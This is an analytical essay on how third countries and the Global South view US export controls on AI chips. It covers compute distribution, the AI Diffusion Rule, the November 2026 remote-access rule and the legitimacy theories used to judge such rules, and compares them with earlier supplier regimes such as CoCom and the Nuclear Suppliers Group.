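# How third countries and the Global South judge restrictions on access to AI chips

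## AI chips, the countries that control them, and what legitimacy means

The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips, and the United States decides through its export laws which countries may buy many of them. An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. The United States aims its chip controls mainly at China, but they also cover sales to many other countries, almost none of which helped write them. Countries outside the US-Chinese rivalry, from the Netherlands to Zambia, are usually called third countries. Many of them belong to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, which often act together at the United Nations as the Group of 77.

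These governments' views of the controls matter beyond trade. Some researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI want states to limit or monitor very large concentrations of computing power, whoever owns them. Such a system would cover the same chips and data centres, and it would need the cooperation of countries that are now subject to American licensing.

### A supply chain with very few suppliers

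Training an AI model consists mostly of simple arithmetic repeated an enormous number of times. An ordinary processor is poorly suited to this because it handles relatively few operations at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU) handles thousands in parallel, and developers link hundreds or thousands of GPUs in one data centre to train a large model. The resulting computing power is called compute. Running a finished model for its users, known as inference, is less demanding and can often be done on older chips. The OECD's *AI compute* database sorts chips by what they can do: Nvidia's A100 and H100 can train models, the older V100 can adjust and run existing ones, and the T4 can only run them.

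Old chips quickly lose their value for training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, or nearly seventyfold in three years. A country that loses access to new chips keeps the ones it has but soon cannot use them to compete at the frontier.

Only a handful of companies can make new AI chips. The American firm Nvidia leads the market in design, and its main rivals outside China (Google, AMD and Amazon) are also American. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips. To do so, it depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) identifies the Dutch company ASML as the sole producer of the machines that the most advanced chips require. AI chips also need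 fast memory beside them to keep them supplied with data. *Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter ciphertalk, names three suppliers of this memory: the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron.

Some government can intervene at each of these steps. In December 2024, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, added certain high-bandwidth memory to its list of controlled exports. The research organisation Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could be around 1% by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

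Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this concentration is part of what makes compute governable. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold, while anyone can copy data or an algorithm. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* draws a less comfortable lesson from the same concentration. It uses the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's work on networks to argue that whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off.

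The restrictions have fallen far short of cutting China off completely. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Where the chips are, and who runs them

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

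Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first systematic map of the remainder by going through the websites of six large cloud companies in October 2023. A cloud company rents out computers in its own data centres, which it groups into "regions". The researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 in 30 countries offered GPUs. They sorted the world by the best chip on offer. Besides the US and China, 15 countries and territories had chips fit for training. The researchers called this group the "Compute North", and India was its only member from the Global South. Another 13 had only older chips, better suited to running models, and made up the "Compute South". The rest, which had no such chips, were the "Compute Desert". Taiwan was in the Compute South even though TSMC makes the world's best chips there, because the ranking covered only the chips that cloud regions hosted.

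Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, extended the work to nine providers with about 70% of the global market. Press accounts of the study put the number of countries hosting AI hubs at 32 or 33. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 24 of them had hardware for training, and that Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. The earlier census had also found older GPUs in Argentina, Chile and Peru, but the two counts cover different providers, so the difference does not prove a decline. Both counts record whether a type of chip is available in a place, but not how many are there. The experts whom the Oxford team interviewed thought that counting quantities would make the American lead look even larger.

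Control over a data centre depends on who runs it as well as where it is, because the operating company also answers to its own government. Of the 132 hubs in the 2025 count, American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The European Union hosted 27 hubs, so non-European companies must have run at least 21 of them.

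*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers more than the big cloud companies. It examines who operates each of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the US, using data up to the third quarter of 2024.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% |
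| Companies of the host country, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

The last row is a reason for caution about the others, and Richardson and colleagues think they undercounted Chinese operators. Still, US firms accounted for all the investment that the researchers could link to an American or Chinese operator in 26 countries, while Chinese firms did so in eight. Chinese operators worked in fewer countries overall, mostly in Africa (Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, for example) and South Asia.

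Poorer countries rent most of the computing power they use. The World Bank puts the American share of world cloud exports at 87%. It also estimates that in June 2025 low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in shared commercial data centres, and lower-middle-income countries had 5%. Some governments have responded by sponsoring "sovereign AI" projects, which accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Yet Epoch AI notes that these projects seem to belong more to companies than to states.

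Export controls explain much of this distribution for China, but they did not explain it for most other countries in 2023, when Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked why places under no comparable restriction also had mostly old chips. Their informants gave commercial reasons. New GPUs went first to the market where Nvidia was strongest, cloud companies built their largest clusters near the developers who wanted them, and developers elsewhere could send their training jobs to America with little loss of performance. A government in the Compute Desert may therefore resent the controls for a shortage it would have had anyway. The resentment is still real, and controls can stop a country from closing the gap later.

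### Licences, and goods made outside the United States

Whether an exporter needs a licence from BIS depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, for instance on who may use the chips. It often announces in advance how it is likely to decide. If a destination is under a "presumption of denial", an application will almost certainly fail. Some sales qualify for an exception and need no application.

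Licensing of this kind covers the movement of goods better than their use, since a customer who rents chips in someone else's data centre imports nothing. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* still listed "third-party computing" among the parts of the supply chain open to China. BIS addressed this gap in its rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026.

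An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan can be shipped to a buyer elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States. US law still covers it through the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959 and which Washington has widened repeatedly since 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* page explains that goods a company makes abroad with US technology may fall under US export law. There are two tests. The first is whether the maker used specified American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. The second is whether the seller knows that the product is going to a listed country or company. If both tests are met, the seller needs permission from Washington, even if no American took part in the sale.

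The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) notes that under one version of the rule, a foreign-made item meets the product test if it contains a chip made with a tool derived from listed US technology. American toolmakers supply most of the world's advanced chip factories, so a great many electronic products qualify.

Such a law raises the question of who has the right to make it. States normally claim authority over what happens on their territory and over what their own citizens and companies do anywhere. Richardson and colleagues call these the territorial and the nationality principles. The second gives the US authority over an American cloud company operating in Kenya. Neither covers a Malaysian firm that sells a Taiwanese-made server to an Indonesian buyer, so the US bases its authority over that sale on the server's origins in American technology. Washington justifies this on national security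 grounds, but other governments have no obvious reason to claim the same power or grant it to anyone else.

### What it means to call a rule legitimate

Arguments about chip controls often switch between two senses of "legitimate". *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes issuing rules and using penalties or rewards to secure compliance. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. A chip control can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. If it rests on excellent intelligence that no foreign government has seen, it could be justified even though few people believe it is. Another control might be widely accepted and still do harm.

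Perceived, or sociological, legitimacy is the kind that affects how governments behave. A rule has it when those subject to the rule believe that its maker has the right to make it and that it deserves to be followed. In an influential 1995 article, the sociologist Mark Suchman stressed that this belief is always relative to the norms and values of a particular group, so Washington and Brasília may judge the same rule differently.

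Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn, writing in 2019 about international organisations, trace belief in an institution's legitimacy to how it reaches decisions (procedure) and what those decisions achieve (performance). Buchanan and Keohane add purpose, counting it against an institution if its conduct departs from the goals it professes. A government might therefore judge a chip rule by its procedure, performance and purpose.

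One way to judge a rule's legitimacy is to ask whether those affected had a say in making it, whether its makers gave reasons, and whether anyone can appeal. BIS issued the December 2024 controls as an "interim final rule", which can take effect before BIS has dealt with public comments. Foreign firms and governments may comment but have no vote.

A limit on chips may be meant to keep weapons out of dangerous hands, to keep American companies ahead, or quite possibly both. A government may accept the security aim but reject the commercial one, and it has to guess how much each aim shaped the limit.

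Countries can judge a rule by what it does, including the burdens it places on them, its benefits, and how it compares with the arrangements that could realistically replace it. A rule made through a poor procedure can gain some acceptance if it visibly works.

These theories need some care when applied to export controls, because Buchanan and Keohane, like Tallberg and Zürn, had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which states choose to join. No third country joined the US export control system, so that system starts from a weak position on procedure. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted all countries into tiers of access before the US government dropped it, did not improve that position.

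Compliance with a rule is poor evidence that a state considers it legitimate. In 1999, the political scientist Ian Hurd distinguished three reasons why states follow rules: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a conviction that the rule is legitimate. If a data-centre company in a third country turns away a customer on a US blacklist, an observer can't tell from the refusal alone whether the company fears fines or the loss of its chip supply, whether it values its American partners more than this client, or whether its managers and government think the customer should not have the chips.

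A government that complies out of fear does so only while the controls are enforced, and one that complies out of self-interest does so only until it gets a better offer, such as adequate chips from a Chinese supplier. Belief that the controls are legitimate can outlast both enforcement and the arrival of a better offer, so it would be very valuable to any regime that has to operate where inspectors cannot look. Suchman would call support based on advantage "pragmatic" legitimacy. For chip controls it is more useful to separate interest from belief, because a government that complies to get its next shipment has not committed to complying after that.

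There is no reason to expect third countries to agree on this. Some, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, are indispensable suppliers and restrict exports themselves. Others mainly want to use AI soon. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty over AI for countries behind the technological frontier. Countries also disagree about what "sovereignty" means. *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, finds the European Union, Malaysia and India pursuing different versions of it, with the EU grading cloud services by how European their ownership is. A finance ministry that wants data-centre investment may also see American conditions quite differently from the foreign ministry in the same government.

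## How US chip rules sort the world's countries

The conditions a government faces depend largely on which of BIS's lettered lists, called country groups, its country is on. BIS's rules for a given product refer to these groups. Group A:5 holds close allies and partners of the United States. Group D holds countries of concern, with a number for the type of concern: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo. According to a legal commentary in the National Law Review (2026), D:5 contains 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A country can be in several groups at once, and BIS can change its groups by amending the regulations.

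The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to China and to certain blacklisted companies. A year later BIS extended them to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever it operates. Buyers in most other countries, including Brazil and Poland, still needed no licence.

### How BIS measures computing power

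BIS sets its limits in total processing performance (TPP) because one new chip can do the work of several old ones, so a simple count of chips would soon mean little. The formula multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per number

The formula doubles the number of multiply-accumulate operations because each one consists of a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,978 trillion individual multiplications and additions a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of 15,824. The National Law Review commentary uses 15,832, which comes from rounding the speed to 1,979 trillion.

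Each H100 counts for 15,824 TPP, so the most important threshold in the November 2026 rule, 12 million TPP, equals about 758 H100s. A buyer would also pass it with 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or with five of the large racks in which Nvidia sells them.

The strictest controls cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. They also cover chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more that have high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise build a large cluster from many small chips.

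### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended chip licence requirements to every destination, with exceptions that divided countries into three tiers.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It excluded 17 of the European Union's 27 members and every country in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

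BIS gave two grounds for its choice of partners. A partner's government had to have measures against the resale or transfer of advanced technology to forbidden users. The country also needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI for the security and foreign policy interests it shared with Washington. This second condition is about political alignment, so a government could improve its customs inspections and prosecute smugglers and still not meet it.

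Companies based in the top tier could buy unlimited chips for use there once they had signed a certificate. They had to promise not to pass the chips on to outsiders, and not to rent a company from outside the tier enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. So an Indian developer could not get around the limits on India by renting a very large cluster in Germany, unless BIS agreed.

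BIS kept its existing rules for the bottom tier, which consists of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. It would presumptively deny any application from these places or from their companies operating elsewhere.

All other countries were in the middle tier. Each could receive chips worth 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could raise this limit by up to 100% for a government that gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. A single buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, if the exporter shipped directly to that buyer and notified BIS.

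BIS argued that the caps would let middle-tier countries develop any model short of the frontier. The rule also placed no new restrictions on using American models over the internet, so a government that mainly wanted AI services for its hospitals or tax office would have lost little. The rule would have been much harder on a country that hoped to train leading models itself or become a regional centre for cloud computing.

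As evidence of diversion, BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. This supports watching Chinese subsidiaries more closely, but it only partly justifies one default cap for every country in the middle tier, whatever its record. BIS also argued more broadly that any export of advanced chips adds some risk of theft, even when they go to a careful ally, and that this risk matters most at the frontier. It therefore wanted the largest clusters to be in the places it trusted most.

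BIS also justified the rule in the official text by saying that national security requires the United States to maintain its technological leadership in AI, and it cited the export control statute in support. Under that statute, commercial leadership counts as a security interest, so the rule's security and commercial aims are hard to separate.

### Approved data-centre companies

A data-centre company could get far more chips by becoming a "validated end user". Several US agencies first had to review its security arrangements and business relationships. There were two kinds of approval, and only companies headquartered in certain countries could get the more generous one.

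Companies based in the United States or a partner country could apply for universal status, which allowed them to build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries under a single authorisation. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power within the top tier and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed at most 70,000 in India, regardless of demand there.

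National status was open to companies from the middle tier too. It came with a separate ceiling for each company in each country, which rose every quarter through 2026:

| Period | Ceiling per company per country (TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS chose these figures to keep such companies about twelve months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. Under its forecast, the ordinary country cap would have become tighter, because it stayed fixed while the company ceiling was set to rise eightfold by 2027. By then one approved company could have held more than six times the default allocation for its whole country, and its chips would not have counted against that allocation.

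The tiers were less rigid than they looked on a map. A middle-tier country with several approved companies could have built up a great deal of compute, but all of it would have depended on American approval of each company and on ceilings that BIS intended to review every year. BIS invited public comments until 15 May 2025, the same day companies had to start complying with most of the rule.

### The rule's withdrawal, and an opening for China

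On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The agency said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the decision followed protests from industry and from American allies and partners.

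The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. It had turned some older guidance into law, so companies could not be sure which parts of that guidance still applied.

In the meantime, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy towards China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, and AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies with a TPP of 20,919.

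An exporter must meet a long list of conditions before BIS will consider an application on this basis:

- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
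- An independent laboratory based in the United States must test the chips there before they leave.

Case-by-case review does not guarantee approval, but China, the main target of the controls, now had a way to apply for chips better than the H100, while the other arms-embargoed countries did not. The supply conditions protect only customers in the United States, so a buyer in Kenya or Chile has no comparable assurance that sales to China will not delay its order.

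The change also applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. Chips sent on from a third country remain under a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies operating abroad. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

### Special treatment for the United Arab Emirates

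In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, alongside close American allies (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS also named specific organisations in the UAE that may receive certain advanced chips without a licence.

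Even after the promotion, only approved entities in the UAE can obtain the chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS justified the promotion by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner of the United States and its commitments to protect American technology. Those commitments are part of a wider set of agreements in which Gulf states receive chips in return for aligning with the United States.

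### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the next rule on 15 November 2026 and filed it for public inspection the next day. It took effect on publication on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster confirm. Press reports give several starting dates, probably because the release took several days. Like the Diffusion Rule, it is an interim final rule, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. According to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

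The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally abolished the Diffusion Rule's tiers, caps and data-centre authorisations in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Most countries outside the D groups again face no licence requirement based on destination alone. But BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences that they did not need in practice before. BIS says that they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This is plausible for the four Southeast Asian countries. According to the National Law Review commentary, after Washington tightened its controls on China, they often appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Some of those chips may have gone on to China illegally.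 Chinese customers rented many of the chips in the countries where they were installed, which companies generally considered legal. The import record does not explain why BIS included Brazil.

The licence requirement does not apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must instead report each month on what it delivered, to whom and where. The security argument for this distinction is that American authorities can more easily investigate and punish a company whose parent is in the United States. But the distinction also makes it easier for American cloud companies to get chips than for their local competitors. BIS does not give American-owned companies the same exemption from its separate control on renting chips to Chinese companies.

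BIS will judge applications for the five countries case by case. A separate guide in the National Law Review (2026) lists the factors BIS will consider: the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's own export controls, and the country's coordination with BIS on enforcement. The last two depend on the buyer's government, so a well-run company in Jakarta could be denied chips because Indonesia has weak export laws or does not work closely enough with American investigators. The five governments can, however, use these criteria to see how they could improve their companies' chances.

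BIS's formal policy is more lenient toward many countries on its lists of concern. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports a presumption of approval for D:1 and D:4 destinations and for the UAE, but none of the five gets it. Transactions that involve only preapproved UAE entities need no licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

| Destination | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Since 19 November 2026 |
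|---|---|---|
| The 18 partners | No licence for companies based there or in another partner country, after certification | No licence based on destination |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Country cap of about 50,000 H100s, with more for approved companies | Case-by-case licence, with US-headquartered recipients exempt |
| UAE | The same cap | Presumption of approval, with preapproved entities exempt |
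| Countries in D:1 or D:4, apart from close partners and the arms-embargoed | The same cap | Presumption of approval |
| Most other countries | The same cap | No licence based on destination |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial, apart from the January 2026 policy for China and Macau |

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the group of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens governments that "tolerate evasion" of the rule with consequences that include new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system. The United States could also restrict imports from the country, which would hurt exporters who have never bought an AI chip. Foreign companies and individuals involved could face temporary export bans or a place on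 the Entity List, the BIS blacklist.

The rule also affects countries that want to design their own chips. A factory such as TSMC's must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise by an accepted method. BIS has removed some of those methods for designers from the five countries and from the D groups. Holland & Knight add that designers based outside groups A:1, A:5 and Taiwan cannot become "authorized" designers, and single out Israel's companies as facing immediate disruption. Such a designer needs individual approval from BIS, or the factory needs a licence to deliver its chips. A government that sponsors a national chip in response to import licences may therefore have to apply to BIS again.

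### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The rule's best-known provision concerns rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese for this purpose.

An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 758 of them need a little over half a megawatt, before cooling and other equipment. BIS guidance from May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The new threshold is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a licence, though it applies to the combined capacity that a data centre provides to the restricted companies rather than to a buyer's yearly imports.

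An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads. Use through an intermediary also counts, as when a Malaysian firm rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese client. An operator that takes on too much Chinese business years after the chips are delivered must get a licence, even if it had no part in importing them.

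BIS enforces this by relying on private companies to investigate one another. A chip seller must obtain the data centre's records on its customers, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. A data-centre company in Thailand may therefore have to give confidential information about its customers to a foreign supplier, which must be able to pass it to the American government.

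BIS reviews these licences case by case. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the supplier files a report. The exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images, video or software. Data centres that already served the restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

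The legal basis for restricting remote access is open to dispute. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress never passed a bill, supported by BIS, that would have given the agency power over remote access. BIS responds that it still regulates the hardware and what people do with it. It treats a change to a forbidden use as a transfer of the chips within the country, which its governing law covers.

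BIS has gone further by reinterpreting a 2023 control that required a licence for chips destined "for an entity" from an arms-embargoed country. It now maintains that the phrase always included data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. For a Malaysian operator that relied on the agency's published opinions, following the rules as written in 2024 may not have been enough to comply.

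Foreign operators are likely to notice that the control does not cover chips in Virginia or Texas, because those chips have never left the United States. According to the National Law Review commentary, the text does not stop a Chinese company from renting them there. There may be a security reason for this, since American agencies can supervise a domestic data centre directly. But a Chinese customer turned away in Johor could take its business to an American site without triggering this rule.

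### One data centre in Brazil, with three possible owners

Suppose a company wants to equip a data centre in Brazil with 10,000 H100s. The chips have a combined TPP of 158.24 million, almost six times the yearly exemption in the Diffusion Rule. The company's obligations depend on where it is headquartered.

Under the Diffusion Rule, a Brazilian owner could have applied for an ordinary licence, but the chips would have used just over a fifth of Brazil's default allocation through 2027. A company that could pass the security review would have done better to seek national status. The ceiling for that status was already about 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025, and the chips would not have counted against the country's allocation.

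An American owner could have used universal status. For 10,000 H100s to fall within the 7% limit, it would have had to own the equivalent of at least 143,000 worldwide. It would also have had to keep no more than 25% of its computing power outside the top tier and half of it in the United States. A smaller American company could instead have applied for an ordinary licence, with a presumption of approval. The German owner would have had the same options, without having to keep half its chips in Germany or the United States.

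The November 2026 rule separates the American from the German:

| Owner's headquarters | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Licence counted against Brazil's cap, or national status | Case-by-case licence |
| United States | Universal status, or a licence with presumption of approval | No destination licence, but monthly reports by the supplier |
| Germany | Universal status, or a licence with presumption of approval | Case-by-case licence |

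In Brazil, the German company has lost the advantage that its government's partnership with Washington would have given it. It now faces the same review as its Brazilian competitor, and BIS will consider Brazil's export controls when deciding on the German application. The Brazilian company no longer has a published allocation to rely on and cannot predict what BIS will decide. BIS could approve far more than 50,000 chips for Brazil, or hardly any.

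A data centre's location matters as much as its ownership. If the Brazilian company built the same data centre in Chile, the destination would not trigger a licence requirement unless Washington added Chile to the list.

All three owners would need to monitor their Chinese customers. Each owner, including the American company, would need a licence to continue once companies from China and the other restricted countries together had the use of more than about 758 of the 10,000 chips, or 7.6% of the data centre.

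## The older charge of technology denial against supplier regimes

Developing countries accused richer exporters of "technology denial" decades before anyone restricted access to AI chips. They aimed the accusation mainly at supplier regimes, groups of exporting states that agree on what to withhold from others. A diplomat who objects to chip licences today can therefore draw on familiar arguments, and often on a UN voting record.

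### How suppliers organised themselves

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and, soon afterwards, from China. CoCom met in Paris and had no founding treaty. By the end of the Cold War, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses. A member usually needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to a communist country, so the United States could veto a French or Japanese sale.

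CoCom's members also worried about goods that reached Moscow through neutral countries. The US therefore offered easier licensing to governments outside CoCom that adopted similar controls, and Finland and Switzerland were among those that benefited. The licensing criteria in the November 2026 chip rule similarly reward cooperation.

CoCom closed in March 1994. Four regimes now cover most sensitive trade:

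| Regime | Began | What it covers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1975 | Nuclear materials and equipment, and other goods useful for making nuclear weapons | 48 countries |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | 42 countries and the EU |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | 35 countries |
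| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics and computers | 42 countries |

The members of each regime agree on a list of goods, and each government writes the list into its own law. The regimes are not treaties and do not issue licences, so a company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government. Members tell one another about some of the licences they refuse. In the NSG and the Australia Group, a government is also expected to consult before it approves a sale that another member has refused, because the buyer could otherwise go to another supplier.

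Members decide by consensus who may join and what goes on the lists. A single member can therefore keep out a country that has adopted every control on a list. Consensus can also prevent members from updating the lists. Russia, for instance, belongs to Wassenaar, so it can block additions that most other members would like to use against it.

Wassenaar is much weaker than CoCom was. Its members have no veto over one another's sales, and they pledged in its founding document not to direct the arrangement against any state or group of states. Such a body could hardly have produced the US chip controls on China. The US imposed them on its own and then pressed its allies to follow.

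### What developing countries objected to

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has repeated its objection at successive summits. In the final document of the 2006 summit in Havana, its leaders noted with concern that there were still "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" of material, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. They wanted states to deal with proliferation through negotiated agreements that are universal and do not discriminate. They also said that any control arrangements should be transparent and open to all states.

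The leaders accepted that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was dangerous, but they disputed the right of a self-selected group to decide how to prevent it. Besides this objection to procedure, the word "undue" is also a criticism of how the controls work in practice, because it implies that they block purchases that threaten nobody.

They also had a legal argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons contain similar promises. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from restricting trade with one another in ways incompatible with their obligations under it. Governments such as Iran's and Cuba's concluded that a country which has joined the convention and admits its inspectors should not face a second set of controls written by the Australia Group.

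The suppliers reply that controls make peaceful trade possible. A government that has promised not to help others build nuclear weapons takes a risk whenever one of its companies sells reactor parts. Without the power to investigate buyers and attach conditions, it would have to refuse many sales it can now approve. The NSG describes its guidelines as a way to keep nuclear trade from contributing to weapons without unjustly hindering that trade.

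The suppliers can point to serious failures of control. Iraq bought ingredients and equipment for its chemical weapons from Western companies in the 1980s, and the Australia Group was formed in response. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had parts for Libya's uranium centrifuges made in a Malaysian factory. The factory's owners said they had thought the parts were ordinary industrial components. After the network came to light, the UN Security Council passed resolution 1540 in 2004, which required every state to maintain export controls. Since then it has been hard to argue that such controls are illegitimate in themselves.

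It is much harder to establish how often the controls stop a legitimate purchase. Members share their refusals in confidence, so a rejected buyer may never learn the reason. Even a low refusal rate would not show that such cases are rare, because it leaves out purchases that companies never attempted. Each side has to trust the other, the developing country on whether a restriction was justified and the suppliers on whether the purchase was for a peaceful purpose.

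### The Cray and the PARAM

Powerful computers made this problem especially difficult, because a machine that forecasts the weather can also simulate a nuclear explosion or a missile's flight. In the 1980s, American and Japanese companies made nearly all the world's supercomputers. India wanted one from the American company Cray, partly to forecast the monsoon, on which its harvests depend.

Washington hesitated for years to sell India a supercomputer because India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and was developing missiles. In 1987 the Reagan administration approved the sale of a Cray X-MP/14 for weather forecasting, a less powerful model than the one India had asked for, with restrictions on who could use it and for what. It did not allow the sale of a second Cray to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, a leading research university whose scientists had links to India's defence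 and space programmes.

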